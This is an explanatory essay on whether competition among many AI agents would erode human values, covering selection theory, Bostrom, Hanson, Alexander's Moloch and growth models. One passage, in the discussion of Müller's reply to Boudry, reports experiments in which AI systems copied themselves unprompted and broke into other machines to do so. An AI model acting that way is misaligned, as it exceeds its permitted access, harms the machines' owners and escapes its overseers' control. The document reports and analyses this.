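# What becomes of value in a world of many competing AI agents

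## What is a world of many competing AI agents, and what could be lost in it?

A multipolar scenario is a future in which several or many agents hold power and none controls the rest. In the AI version, most of those agents are programs that pursue goals over many steps, manage resources, and compete and trade with one another and with people. Writers on the long-term future have worried about such a world since the 1990s, and the worry applies even if no AI is malicious or badly made. If agents that put everything into growth outgrow agents that set something aside for art, leisure or kindness, the first group will eventually hold most of the resources, even if nobody wanted that. But human competition has coexisted with trade, law and a good deal of cooperation, and it is an open question how far AI agents would repeat that.

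### One power or many

The opposite of a multipolar scenario is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, or a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another. It can also contain a great variety of independent agents with clashing aims, as a liberal state does. The difference between the two kinds of world is therefore whether anything above the agents can change the terms on which they compete, rather than how many agents there are.

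Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and that it could do real good by ending arms races and steering a population away from evolutionary paths with terrible outcomes. But he also saw that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its people can leave, its rivals can overtake it, and a flourishing neighbour can serve as a model for reform. Under a singleton, none of these remedies is available.

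The word "multipolar" covers worlds that need different tools to analyse. Suppose five AI systems, or the five organisations that own them, hold most of the power. Each one's choices visibly change the position of the other four, so each has to guess what the others will do, and threats, bargains and alliances matter. Game theory describes this situation. For example, UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's school of public policy, describes a model of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost all human work). The firms in the model see enormous value in being first, but unsafe systems might cause a catastrophe. As more firms enter, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed.

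In a world of a hundred million agents, no single one can move a price or strike a deal with all the rest, and an agent that holds back changes little except its own share. Economics and evolutionary theory suit this case better, because they track how shares shift across a population without following any individual's plans. In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) calls a similar picture the AI ecology perspective. It describes a diverse global ecology of AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. Governing so many agents would require something closer to a government than the treaty that five powers might negotiate.

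### When selection applies

Selection is the process by which variants that spread faster make up a growing share of a population. Fitness measures how fast a variant spreads in a given environment, not whether the variant is good. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ (variation), different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (unequal spread), and fitness is heritable, so the offspring of fast spreaders tend to spread fast themselves (inheritance). Godfrey-Smith, in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), calls Lewontin's summary perhaps the most commonly cited.

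None of this requires genes, and Lewontin pointed out that cultural inheritance would serve just as well. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Abundant computing power therefore would not stop selection among AI agents, since slower-spreading agents could grow in number and still shrink as a share of the population.

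*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. They will vary because customers such as armies, banks and private individuals want different things and adapt their systems accordingly. Traits are inherited most simply through copying, since a trained model is a file and a copy starts out identical to the original. Retraining an existing model preserves less, but still most of its traits. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Variants spread unequally whenever a business replaces one model with another, because this makes the new variant more common relative to the old one, even though nothing dies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) adds that rival companies imitate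 the most successful models, so a trait can pass from one company's models to another's.

The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, makes the conditions exact. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, writes it as

$$\bar z(t+1)-\bar z(t)=\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f}{\langle f\rangle},\,z\right)+\sum_n x_n^{\text{sel}}\,(z_n'-z_n).$$

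Here $z$ is any trait, $\bar z$ its average in the population, $f$ fitness and $\langle f\rangle$ average fitness. The covariance is the effect of selection. It is zero if all agents have the same trait, or if the trait makes no difference to how fast they spread. The sum is the effect of transmission, where $x_n^{\text{sel}}$ is the share of type $n$ after selection and $z_n'$ is the average trait among that type's successors. The sum is zero if copies are faithful.

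An invented example shows how the two terms interact. Half of the agents in use ask a person before they spend money, half do not, and businesses make 20 percent more copies of those that do not. If the copies are faithful, the share that ask falls from 50 percent to about 45.5 percent in one round. Developers can cancel this selection by retraining, but to hold the share at 50 percent, they must in every round retrain one in twelve of the copies of agents that do not ask.

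*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) disputes that AI meets the conditions, arguing that heritable variation "is not naturally present in modern AI systems" because many models are single, monolithic entities that cannot generate variation. This is a fair point about a model left alone, but Lewontin's principles don't require variation to come from the model itself, and developers and users supply plenty. Some researchers have also begun to build variation into AI systems. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents modify their own code, evaluate the variants, and keep the successful changes for later generations.

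A more serious doubt is about who does the selecting. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry repeats an argument he made with Simon Friederich that AI meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but people choose with foresight what gets copied. The process therefore resembles the domestication of animals, and breeders can select for docility. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control erodes. They differ from Boudry mainly over how near the ecosystem scenario is, which he thinks is remote. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and in which they broke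 into other machines to do it, though they grant that evolution did not produce this behaviour. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), object that the boundary between the two scenarios will stay hard to govern until someone defines it with measurable thresholds.

The breeder comparison is right about present systems, but it is less conclusive than it seems because the breeders also compete in a multipolar world. A firm that preserves a trait that makes its models less competitive may lose customers to a firm that drops it. Harris models an intermediate case in which AIs design their own successors while humans decide which of them get computing power, so people control fitness but not transmission. His result is a reason not to apply Darwinism loosely to AI, because a successor may have little in common with its parent after even one generation. Without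 further assumptions, average fitness in his model need not rise. It climbs to the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper bound and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself.

### Three standards for preserving value

Whether a multipolar world would preserve value depends on what counts as preserving it, and authors who seem to disagree about the future sometimes disagree only about which standard to use. Under the *share* standard, value survives if humans keep resources and a say in what happens. Under the *values* standard, it survives if someone, human or not, still pursues things that humans care about, such as knowledge, friendship, beauty or fair dealing. Under the *welfare* standard, it survives if there are beings whose lives go well, even if the things they care about wouldn't matter to us.

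In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson supposed that engineers learn to make emulations, or ems (working software copies of particular human brains), before they learn to make human-level AI. Copying is fast and cheap, so ems multiply and wages fall. In Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, as Dafoe summarises it, ems have displaced biological humans economically and live in a Malthusian condition, in which population grows until average income is just enough to sustain and copy its members. If the displaced humans also lost their property and their votes, which Hanson did not say (he expected total wealth to rise), this world would fail the share standard. It could still pass the values standard, because ems begin as copies of people and may go on caring about friends and ideas.

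It is less clear whether the uploads' lives would be good for them. Hanson expected most uploads to value life even when it was hard or short, but selection would have given them that attitude, and a being can value its life even when that life is not going well. Dafoe considers the same scenario a loss of most value that is not adapted to market competition.

Dafoe calls losses of this kind value erosion. He generalises from the worry that intense competition in AI leads developers to cut corners on safety. Wherever a human value trades off against competitive performance, he argues, competition gives decision makers a reason to sacrifice the value. His present-day candidates for erosion are privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. In the long run, he writes, competition could spread forms of life, whether countries, companies or autonomous AIs, that "lock-in bad values".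 In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi reserves the term for cases where competitive pressure permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. This stricter sense is more useful here, because almost any economic change erodes something people value.

Assadi's own concept, the evolutionary future, is different. It means a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen, whether that direction is good or bad. The definition excludes compromises that fully satisfy nobody, as well as competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections or a regulated market. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers migrated, died or took up farming.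 Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because no one chose it.

Farming also shows why the two concepts need separate names. Few foragers would have voted for farming, yet many people today would not vote to undo it. One reason is that competition can change what people want as well as what they get. Assadi notes that if this happens, a later generation that manages to stop competing will choose with values that competition has already shaped.

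### How the question arose

Hanson made the central claim in 1994, arguing that fast and cheap copying could once again make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force in history. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), he applied the same reasoning to space, imagining "seeds" that grow colonies around stars and then launch more seeds. If nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed systems, only colonists whose strategies achieve the highest sustainable average speed stay near the frontier. This prediction doesn't depend on the colonists' psychology, because slower colonists fall behind even if they are wiser or happier.

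Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) applied the argument again to minds and economies, describing scenarios in which competition eliminates even consciousness. His note on singletons proposed as a remedy a power able to change what evolution rewards. In 2008 Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow everyone else. If one did, a multipolar world would hardly get started. The same year, Hanson argued in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) brought the idea to a much larger readership as a general account of how competitors sacrifice whatever does not help them win.

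For a while few academics followed. Interest revived after Hendrycks's paper. Boudry and Friederich answered it in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the exchange between Boudry and Müller's group in 2026. These recent writers have working AI systems to argue over, whereas Hanson in 1994 had to reason about minds that nobody could build.

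The world in late 2026 is multipolar, but unevenly. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the leading models, and they are few enough that game theory is the natural tool for analyzing them. But a single company can run many agents. Lo and Zhao report that in September 2026 OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents shared intermediate findings, reached a solution in about 88 hours, and took another 17 hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check. They all worked for one company on one task, so they added nothing to the number of independent powers. Personal agents, which now act for millions of users, come closer to a world of very many independent powers because their users want different things. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify,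 are some months behind the leading systems. They are the hardest case for the breeder comparison because, once the files are released, the original developer no longer decides who copies them or what the copies become.

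## Why might competition remove what we value?

Farming spread even though it probably left early farmers hungrier and sicker than foragers. Suppose a valley can feed 100 people who hunt and gather, or 1,000 who farm. After some generations, a band that farms has ten times as many fighters as its neighbours, so the neighbours must farm too or give up the land. The farmers can't easily go back, because wild food would feed only 100 of them. Every family may choose sensibly at every step, and the valley still ends up with a way of life that its first inhabitants might have refused.

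### What farming shows

The evidence that farming actually spread this way, and that it left people worse off, is uneven. On health, Assadi relies on reviews by Clark Spencer Larsen and Patricia Lambert, who use skeletons to study past diets and diseases. Many early farming populations show worse teeth and more signs of malnutrition and infection than foragers. But skeletons are an imperfect record of health. A disease that kills quickly leaves no mark on bone, so a person whose skeleton has lesions may have outlived a neighbour whose skeleton has none.

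Assadi cites a 1991 genetic study of how farming spread, by Robert Sokal and colleagues, and calls territorial competition "at least a plausible interpretation" of such results. In an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he adds that some people think ancient DNA has since strengthened the case. Ancient DNA does suggest that incoming farmers largely replaced the foragers in Europe. But in parts of the Near East, local foragers seem to have taken up farming themselves, which looks more like choice or imitation than conquest.

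We can mostly only guess what people would have chosen. Assadi concedes that no reluctant farmers left accounts of their reasons, and that farming may have been better. He thinks the story is plausible enough to make the same worry about the future worth considering, which seems about right. Farming is good evidence that a huge and lasting change can happen without anyone choosing it, but weaker evidence that such changes make life worse. It does not show that competition removes what people care about, since farmers still sang and loved their children. Anyone who fears that kind of loss needs a further argument that these things would become a handicap in some future environment.

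### Bostrom's two scenarios

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argued that competition might remove what we value. He challenged what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution will probably go on producing good things because it has already produced minds, then language, science and long lives.

His first objection is that observers would look back on an unbroken record of success whether life's prospects were good or bad. Suppose that on 99.9 percent of the planets where life appears, it dies out before anyone can wonder about its origins. Everyone who does wonder lives on one of the other planets, where life has survived. They would see the same record if life nearly always succeeded. As long as there are enough planets for some observers to exist either way, the record is equally likely in both cases, so it favours neither view.

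This objection covers only the steps that had to happen before anyone could ask the question. It doesn't apply to the past few centuries, because observers in 1700 could have watched living standards fall. For recent progress, Bostrom needs his second objection, that a real trend can still end. Human nature is in what he calls an evolutionary disequilibrium. People want sex, company and a few children much more than they want as many descendants as possible, and they reproduce slowly, so incomes have grown faster than population. Minds that can copy themselves at will might end this very quickly.

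Assadi also distrusts modern experience because technology now changes so fast that selection has little time to weed out institutions that are inefficient at any given level of technology. His example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably hurt their economies. If technology one day stopped changing, selection would have much more time to act on such customs.

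Bostrom's first scenario, the "mindless outsourcers", starts with uploads, his word for emulations. It then goes roughly as follows:

1. Researchers learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as its arithmetic or its command of language, and to connect them to parts of other minds.
2. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so standards spread.
3. Uploads start to rent abilities they used to have. An upload that rarely does its accounts buys time on an arithmetic module. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that scans its goals and manages its life.
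4. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient, and over time they lose out.

At the end there may be an economy more intricate than anything that exists today, with no conscious being in it.

Bostrom sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind on neurons and a mind on silicon, so he doesn't mind machines replacing biological humans, but he thinks it would be a catastrophe if they were the wrong kind of machines. Most people value a corporation only for what it does for human beings, and nobody thinks a surgeon wrongs a piece of brain tissue by removing it to help the patient. A future containing only things like corporations and pieces of brain could be very rich and have nobody to enjoy the wealth.

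Nobody knows whether splitting up minds would be more efficient, and Bostrom concedes that it might not be. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, and both might need a matching executive module. The most efficient bundle would then be roughly the size of a human mind. He cites Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that companies do many jobs in-house because dealing with outside suppliers adds costs. Minds might stay whole for a similar reason. Bostrom replies that human minds may be the best design only for brains, which can't copy their parts or send each other large amounts of data. He sees no compelling reason to be confident that the best design would still look human without those limits.

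It is just as uncertain whether a network of rented modules would be unconscious. Bostrom offers no theory of consciousness that would settle the question. He doesn't need one, because he is trying to make readers less confident that evolution will go well and doesn't claim that this future will happen.

In Bostrom's second scenario, "all work and no fun", minds stay conscious but lose most of what makes their lives good. He suggests that much of the meaning in human life comes from enjoying things like humour, love, games, art and friendship for their own sake. Humans have a taste for these because it was adaptive for their ancestors, but it may not be adaptive in a very different economy. The fittest worker might do drab, repetitive work without a break to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

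This second scenario is more plausible because it requires only that time spent on other things be a net loss. Nobody has to take minds apart or know what consciousness is. People who never rest do worse work, so for humans the condition is false at the extreme, but it could easily be true of a mind that its owner can edit or restart every morning from a rested copy.

### Art and play as signals

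Humans and other animals do much that looks useless. Biologists explain much of it as costly signalling. For example, only a fit peacock can survive with an extravagant tail, so peahens can rely on the tail as a sign of fitness. Dancing, poetry and expensive clothes may work similarly among people, by advertising health, wealth or good allies. Play, and even consciousness, might therefore survive among advanced minds because they are hard to fake. Bostrom can't rule this out, but he gives three reasons to doubt it.

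He notes that many displays in nature are about attracting mates, whereas uploads would reproduce by copying. This is the weakest of the three, because the passage he quotes on flamboyant display also mentions prestige contests between nations, which build huge road systems and land people on the Moon. Those contests don't depend on sex.

He also expects agents to find ways to prove their qualities that use fewer resources. A bank already checks a borrower's statements and ignores the Rolex, and future agents could let an auditor inspect them directly. This kind of proof would still be hard to fake, but an honest agent would need far fewer resources to provide it than to put on a display. The argument is strong for software, because an auditor could run as many tests as it liked on an exact copy. It is weaker for a quality like loyalty under pressure, because tests may not be able to reproduce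 the circumstances that matter.

Bostrom's last reason is that a costly signal can survive without being valuable in itself. At potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, Kwakiutl chiefs competed for status by publicly destroying large amounts of wealth. Even if future minds use costly signals, he thinks it is an open question whether those signals would have value in themselves, like a nightingale's song, or lack it, like a toad's croak.

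### Two ways to lose

Bostrom uses the term *eudaemonic* for agents that remain conscious and do some things for their own sake. He describes two ways fitter agents could outcompete them. In one, the eudaemonic agents gradually lose their resources and die out. In the other, they survive, perhaps in the same numbers, while the fitter agents multiply. For example, a million eudaemonic agents make up half of a population of two million. If the population grows to a trillion and their number stays the same, they make up one in a million, even though none of them has to become poorer.

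Bostrom regards the second outcome as a disaster too, because the fitness-maximisers would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. But this judgement depends on counting good lives that never happen as a loss. People who mainly want their own community and way of life to survive might find the second outcome acceptable if their property stayed safe, which he doubts.

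Bostrom later puts less weight on the share of resources that eudaemonic agents hold. He writes that the goal is to maximise their total resources, or at least to keep that total from falling to zero. Robots that own property and feel nothing could reduce eudaemonic agents' share but still leave them with more in total, if the robots enlarge the economy enough.

Bostrom is also unsure that eudaemonic agents, the less efficient kind, would die out in an open war over resources. Unlike plants competing for ground, advanced agents can negotiate, and they might be able to commit themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance. Some eudaemonic agents could then make a good deal with the coalition that goes on to win. Bostrom thinks this route to safety would be risky and require large sacrifices, which is one reason he prefers a singleton.

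### Alexander's race to the bottom

In Bostrom's scenarios, one kind of agent replaces another. Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* also covers cases where the same people remain but end up acting in ways they all regret. Moloch is a god associated with child sacrifice in the Bible. Alexander borrowed him from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* to answer a question from C. S. Lewis: if the Earth could be fair and everyone glad and wise, what prevents it? Many readers take Moloch to stand for capitalism. In a passage reproduced on the slides of *Metaphysical Demons in Organizational Theory*, Alexander agrees that capitalism is a big part of what Moloch represents but says it doesn't quite fit.

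In his general pattern, people competing for one thing get the chance to gain an advantage by sacrificing something else they value. Those who do so get ahead, and the others must do the same or drop out. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody is ahead, and they have all lost what they gave up. This can repeat until they have nothing left to give up.

His best-known example is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so together the farms wipe out their own profits. A filter that costs $300 a month stops one farm's pollution. If $k$ farms run without filters, monthly profits are

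$$\pi_{\text{filter}} = 700-k, \qquad \pi_{\text{no filter}} = 1000-k.$$

With every filter on, every farm earns $700. An owner who switches off their filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra pollution, a gain of $299 however many others have already switched off. The first owner to do it earns $999. Once 300 have done it, they earn $700 again, and those who still filter earn $400. Each of those remaining would still gain by switching off, and if they all do, everyone earns nothing. A voluntary pact doesn't solve the problem, because each owner does best if all the others sign and they don't.

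Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander appears to assume 100 percent selfish behaviour, and suggests that niceness can win if the figure is only 95 percent. On one simple reading, 95 percent selfishness means that each owner values a dollar of anyone else's profit at five cents. Running a filter is then worth $1 + 0.05 \times 999$, or about $51 a month, to its owner. The filter costs $300, so this wouldn't save the lake. The owners would have to value each other's dollars at about 30 cents. Even 5 percent can be enough when the sacrifice is small compared with the damage it prevents, as it would be if the filter cost $40.

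Over a longer period, selection also works against kind owners. An owner who filters because they care about others still earns $300 a month less than one who doesn't filter. If farms expand by reinvesting their profits, the owners who don't filter will gradually take over the lake, unless someone changes the rules or the kind owners find a way to deal only with each other.

Still, much of what we value has survived a lot of competition. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that perfect competition would destroy everything except what competitors compete on. He infers that actual competition is imperfect, because much else plainly remains.

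Alexander gave four explanations for this. People have *slack*, spare resources they can use for things that don't help them compete. There are physical limits to what can be sacrificed, since even a slave owner has to let slaves eat and sleep. Competition often rewards giving people what they want, as when firms compete for customers. People can also coordinate, for example through governments. He thought only coordination would last, because he expected better technology to weaken the other three protections.

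Markets protect what customers value only as far as the customers, or someone acting for them, can tell what they are getting. In an example that Zvi quotes, coffee growers discover a toxic pesticide that raises their yields and makes their customers ill. The customers don't know about it, and the government hasn't regulated it yet. Selling to customers no longer quite requires satisfying them, so competition pushes growers towards the pesticide.

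### Could a poor emulation have a good life?

Hanson agrees that slack is temporary. His 2009 blog post *This is the Dream Time* describes the present as a brief, unusual period in which people are rich enough to hold beliefs and keep customs that don't help them survive. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Assadi gives the example of a subsistence fisherman, who won't survive long if he is wrong about where the fish are. Assadi's opinion of a rebellion in Russia, by contrast, has almost no effect on his own fitness.

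The fisherman may also believe in water spirits, which weakens the contrast. Assadi answers that strange beliefs can be useful. He mentions caribou hunters in Canada who chose where to hunt by divination with bones, which made their movements too random for the caribou to learn to avoid them. He admits that we would need something like a list of all beliefs to know how many are useful in this way.

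Hanson expects our distant descendants to live near subsistence again but to be basically happy. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes such a world in detail. Most ems (emulated human minds) are copies of a small number of exceptionally productive humans. They work for most of their waking hours, but they need never be hungry, ill or in serious pain, and they live and work in beautiful virtual surroundings because simulated luxury is cheap. They still have friends, lovers and colleagues. Poverty doesn't show that such lives are bad. Most humans in history were poor, and few people would say that most of those lives were not worth living.

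Alexander doesn't think these ems would keep their friends and lovers. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), on his blog Slate Star Codex, he argues that brutal competition among minds that can edit themselves and each other would eliminate everything that isn't maximally productive, including love, family, art and hobbies. The title refers to Bostrom's later description of a technologically brilliant society with nobody to benefit.

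Much of this disagreement is about facts. Hanson supposes that engineers will learn to copy brains long before they understand them well enough to redesign them. A productive em would then still need rest and company, because the human it came from needed them. Alexander supposes that editing ems will be easy. His assumption seems more accurate for AI systems not copied from brains, since developers already retrain their models to change how they behave. Whether ems or heavily edited minds would be conscious is also a factual question, though nobody knows how to answer it.

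Other parts of the disagreement would remain even if everyone knew the facts. A mind might work without pause, love the work and want nothing else. Someone who judges a life by how satisfied the mind is would call this a good life, and might welcome a trillion such lives. Bostrom would call a world of such workers radically impoverished, even if all of them were conscious. Asking the workers wouldn't settle the disagreement because, as Assadi points out, the agents in almost any future will probably think their world is a reasonable way for things to be.

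Both kinds of disagreement appeared in June 2026, when *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether multipolar worlds will compete away more than 90 percent of the net value that would otherwise survive. The eight readers who commented are a small, self-selected group, so their reasons are more useful than a count of who agreed.

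Dawn Drescher agreed as strongly as the scale allowed, and considered large-scale suffering a much worse danger in a multipolar world than lost value. Paolo Bova pointed to models of AI races in which competitors cut back on safety even when they bear much of the risk themselves, but added that sophisticated AI systems might find ways to coordinate. Two others doubted that a multipolar world would stay multipolar. Ozzie Gooen thought that halfway reasonable powers could have smart AIs negotiate for them. He still thought humanity would probably settle for a future with 90 percent less value than his own ideal, but he attributed this to what people want and said the number of powers had little to do with it.

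## How fast would less competitive agents lose ground?

A loss of 90 percent of what people value could take ten years or ten thousand, and a slow loss leaves more time for someone to stop it. The speed depends mainly on how much the less competitive agents give up and how much growth is still to come.

### Two growth rates

Suppose two groups of agents start with equal wealth. The first reinvests everything it earns, so its wealth grows at a rate $g$. The second spends a fraction $c$ of its earnings on things it values that bring in no money, such as music or caring for friends, so its wealth grows at $g(1-c)$. After $t$ years, the ratio of the second group's wealth to the first's is

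$$\frac{e^{g(1-c)t}}{e^{gt}}=e^{-cgt}.$$

If $g$ is 10 percent a year and $c$ is 10 percent, the ratio falls by about 1 percent a year and halves in roughly 70 years. After 500 years it is $e^{-5}$, and the second group holds about 0.7 percent of all wealth. With growth of 100 percent a year, the same decline takes 50 years.

The spenders never get poorer. By the end of either period their wealth has multiplied about 35 billion billion times, which is implausible as a forecast. But the ratio depends on total growth, however long it takes. If the first group's wealth has grown by a factor $G$, the ratio is $G^{-c}$. With $c$ at 10 percent, the ratio halves every time the first group's wealth doubles ten times. Any physical limit on growth therefore also limits how far the spenders can fall behind. The table gives the spenders' share of all wealth, starting from 50 percent.

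| Fraction of earnings spent | After thousandfold growth | After billionfold growth | After growth by a factor of $10^{21}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 48 percent | 45 percent | 38 percent |
| 10 percent | 33 percent | 11 percent | 0.8 percent |
| 50 percent | 3 percent | 0.003 percent | almost nothing |

Agents that give up 1 percent of their earnings can compete for a very long time, while agents that give up half lose almost everything fairly soon. Nobody knows whether a good life would cost an AI agent closer to 1 percent of its earnings or closer to half.

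Agents whose spending grows with their wealth keep losing ground, but those with fixed needs fall behind by only a limited amount. Suppose the second group starts with \$100 and spends \$1 a year however rich it becomes. At 10 percent growth, that is a tenth of its earnings in the first year but a negligible fraction later, so its wealth never falls below 0.9 times the first group's.

The model assumes that property is secure, that growth can continue indefinitely, and that nobody's values change. The first assumption especially favors the spenders. Without secure property, they could lose everything once the wealth gap is wide enough for the richer group to take it by force.

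### Income when minds can be copied

Minds that can copy themselves have another problem, because their numbers may grow faster than the output they share. Suppose output doubles every year and the number of copies doubles every month. After a year there is twice as much output and 4,096 times as many copies, so average income per copy has fallen by a factor of 2,048. A copy that began on \$100,000 a year would now earn about \$49 a year.

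Bostrom thinks the number of emulations might double in days or less, since a copy needs no childhood before it can start work. A government that guaranteed every copy a minimum income and let them all multiply freely would soon go bankrupt. Settling space would only delay this. Even if civilisation spread in every direction at the speed of light, its resources would grow as a power of time, which exponential copying would eventually overtake.

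Income can't keep falling like this, because copies cost money. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson guesses that the first brain emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Whoever pays for a copy, whether an investor or the emulation itself, will want to earn the money back, so the copying stops when wages no longer cover the cost.

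Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, works out where this happens. Let $P$ be the price of a computer that can do one worker's job, $I$ the interest rate, and $\delta$ the rate at which computer prices are falling. Investors are just willing to buy another machine when its yearly wage is

$$w=(I+\delta)P.$$

The buyer gives up interest on the money and the savings from waiting for a cheaper machine. For example, if the computer costs \$1,000, interest is 10 percent and prices halve every two years (about 35 percent a year), the machine has to earn about \$450 a year. If wages are higher than that, investors make more copies until wages come down. When the computer's price halves, the minimum wage it has to earn halves too.

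With parameters that Hanson considers conservative, the arrival of such machines raises economic growth from 4.3 to 45 percent a year. The number of machine minds then doubles about every ten months, and their wages halve every two years, which is steep but far slower than a 2,048-fold fall in a year. Hanson takes the fall in computer prices as given and leaves out running costs such as electricity, which could keep wages from falling as far as the price of chips.

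A limit on copying could stop the fall much earlier. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson considers laws that would allow only robots "born" rich enough to live in leisure. He expects that without harsh worldwide enforcement, the profits from cheap robots would create a huge black market.

*What the Future Holds*, a summary of a conversation with Hanson, predicts that machines will vastly outnumber humans and earn only their subsistence, while humans consume well above that level. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that if machines could make more of themselves, growth would rise dramatically and labour's share of income would fall, but wages might rise or fall, depending partly on how much natural resources matter.

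If Hanson is right about machine wages, agents with other interests would be worse off than the two-group model suggests. If a copy has to work all its available hours just to cover its costs, one that spends a tenth of those hours with friends earns 10 percent less and runs at a loss, so nobody will pay to make another. It can survive if the time with friends makes it better at its job, or if it owns enough property to live partly on the income. Security of property then matters even more than it did in the first model, because a copy whose hobbies don't improve its work would go bankrupt without that income.

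### A race for unowned space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson also explains why only the fastest colonists stay at the frontier. He assumes that the first seed to reach an "oasis", such as a star, keeps it, and that colonists have different values and are free to act on them. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving and that the race has lasted long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

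If a colony launches $N$ seeds and, on average, one in $A$ survives the journey, the colony has an average of $N/A$ successors. Hanson shows that this average must be exactly one at the very front, though we might expect the winners to have as many successors as possible.

If one seed in 500 survives, a colony that waits until it has built 1,000 seeds will have two successors on average. A rival that leaves with 500 will have only one, but sooner. If its descendants do the same, they will pull further ahead with every generation and reach the empty oases first. Colonists at the front therefore convert all their spare growth into speed. A colony that devoted a tenth of its resources to gardens could launch only 450 seeds in the same time as the rival. It would average 0.9 successors, and its line would gradually disappear from the front unless its descendants gave up the gardens.

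Hanson's results are less extreme than his title, which suggests that the colonists burn everything. Some oases always stay empty because seeds die on the way and have trouble finding free oases. A region the wave has passed through can contain large amounts of unused resources. Few colonists stay behind to use them, though, and those who do are in a hurry to catch up.

The outcome also depends on how many times colonists have to stop and launch again. At 0.9 successors per stop, the garden-keepers' line shrinks to 73 percent of its original size after three stops and 0.003 percent after a hundred. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so selection acts over many generations. If seeds could fly directly to distant galaxies, there would be only a few generations, and competition among colonists might lead to different strategies.

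Hanson's model treats occupied oases as secure, since it leaves out differences in how hard they are to defend. It therefore doesn't show how easy defence would be in space. The race in the model also has no natural end, which matters a good deal for anyone hoping to save resources for later.

### Why not spend later?

The spenders in these models lose because they spend too early. Agents that care about the distant future could avoid this by competing as hard as everyone else now and spending once the competition is over. *The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik, 2013) discusses a version of this argument that the AI researcher Paul Christiano published in 2013. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. The first would be foolish to start by making people happy while the second takes over everything. It should gather resources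 just as aggressively, or join with others to stop its rival.

In the two-group model, this means setting $c$ to zero until the agents are ready to spend. The ratio then stays at one until that point, regardless of what the second group eventually wants to buy. If it waits 500 years at 10 percent growth, it will have 148 times as much as if it had spent a tenth of its earnings all along.

Carl Shulman made a similar argument about space colonization in 2012, as Tomasik notes. A probe that can build a colony must already carry an enormous amount of information, so an instruction to start creating good lives after the race would add almost nothing to its weight. Even if the instruction slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. Ordinary accidents along the way would matter more. Because the universe is expanding,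 most galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach, so the race would end before such a small delay could matter, as it eventually would in an endless universe.

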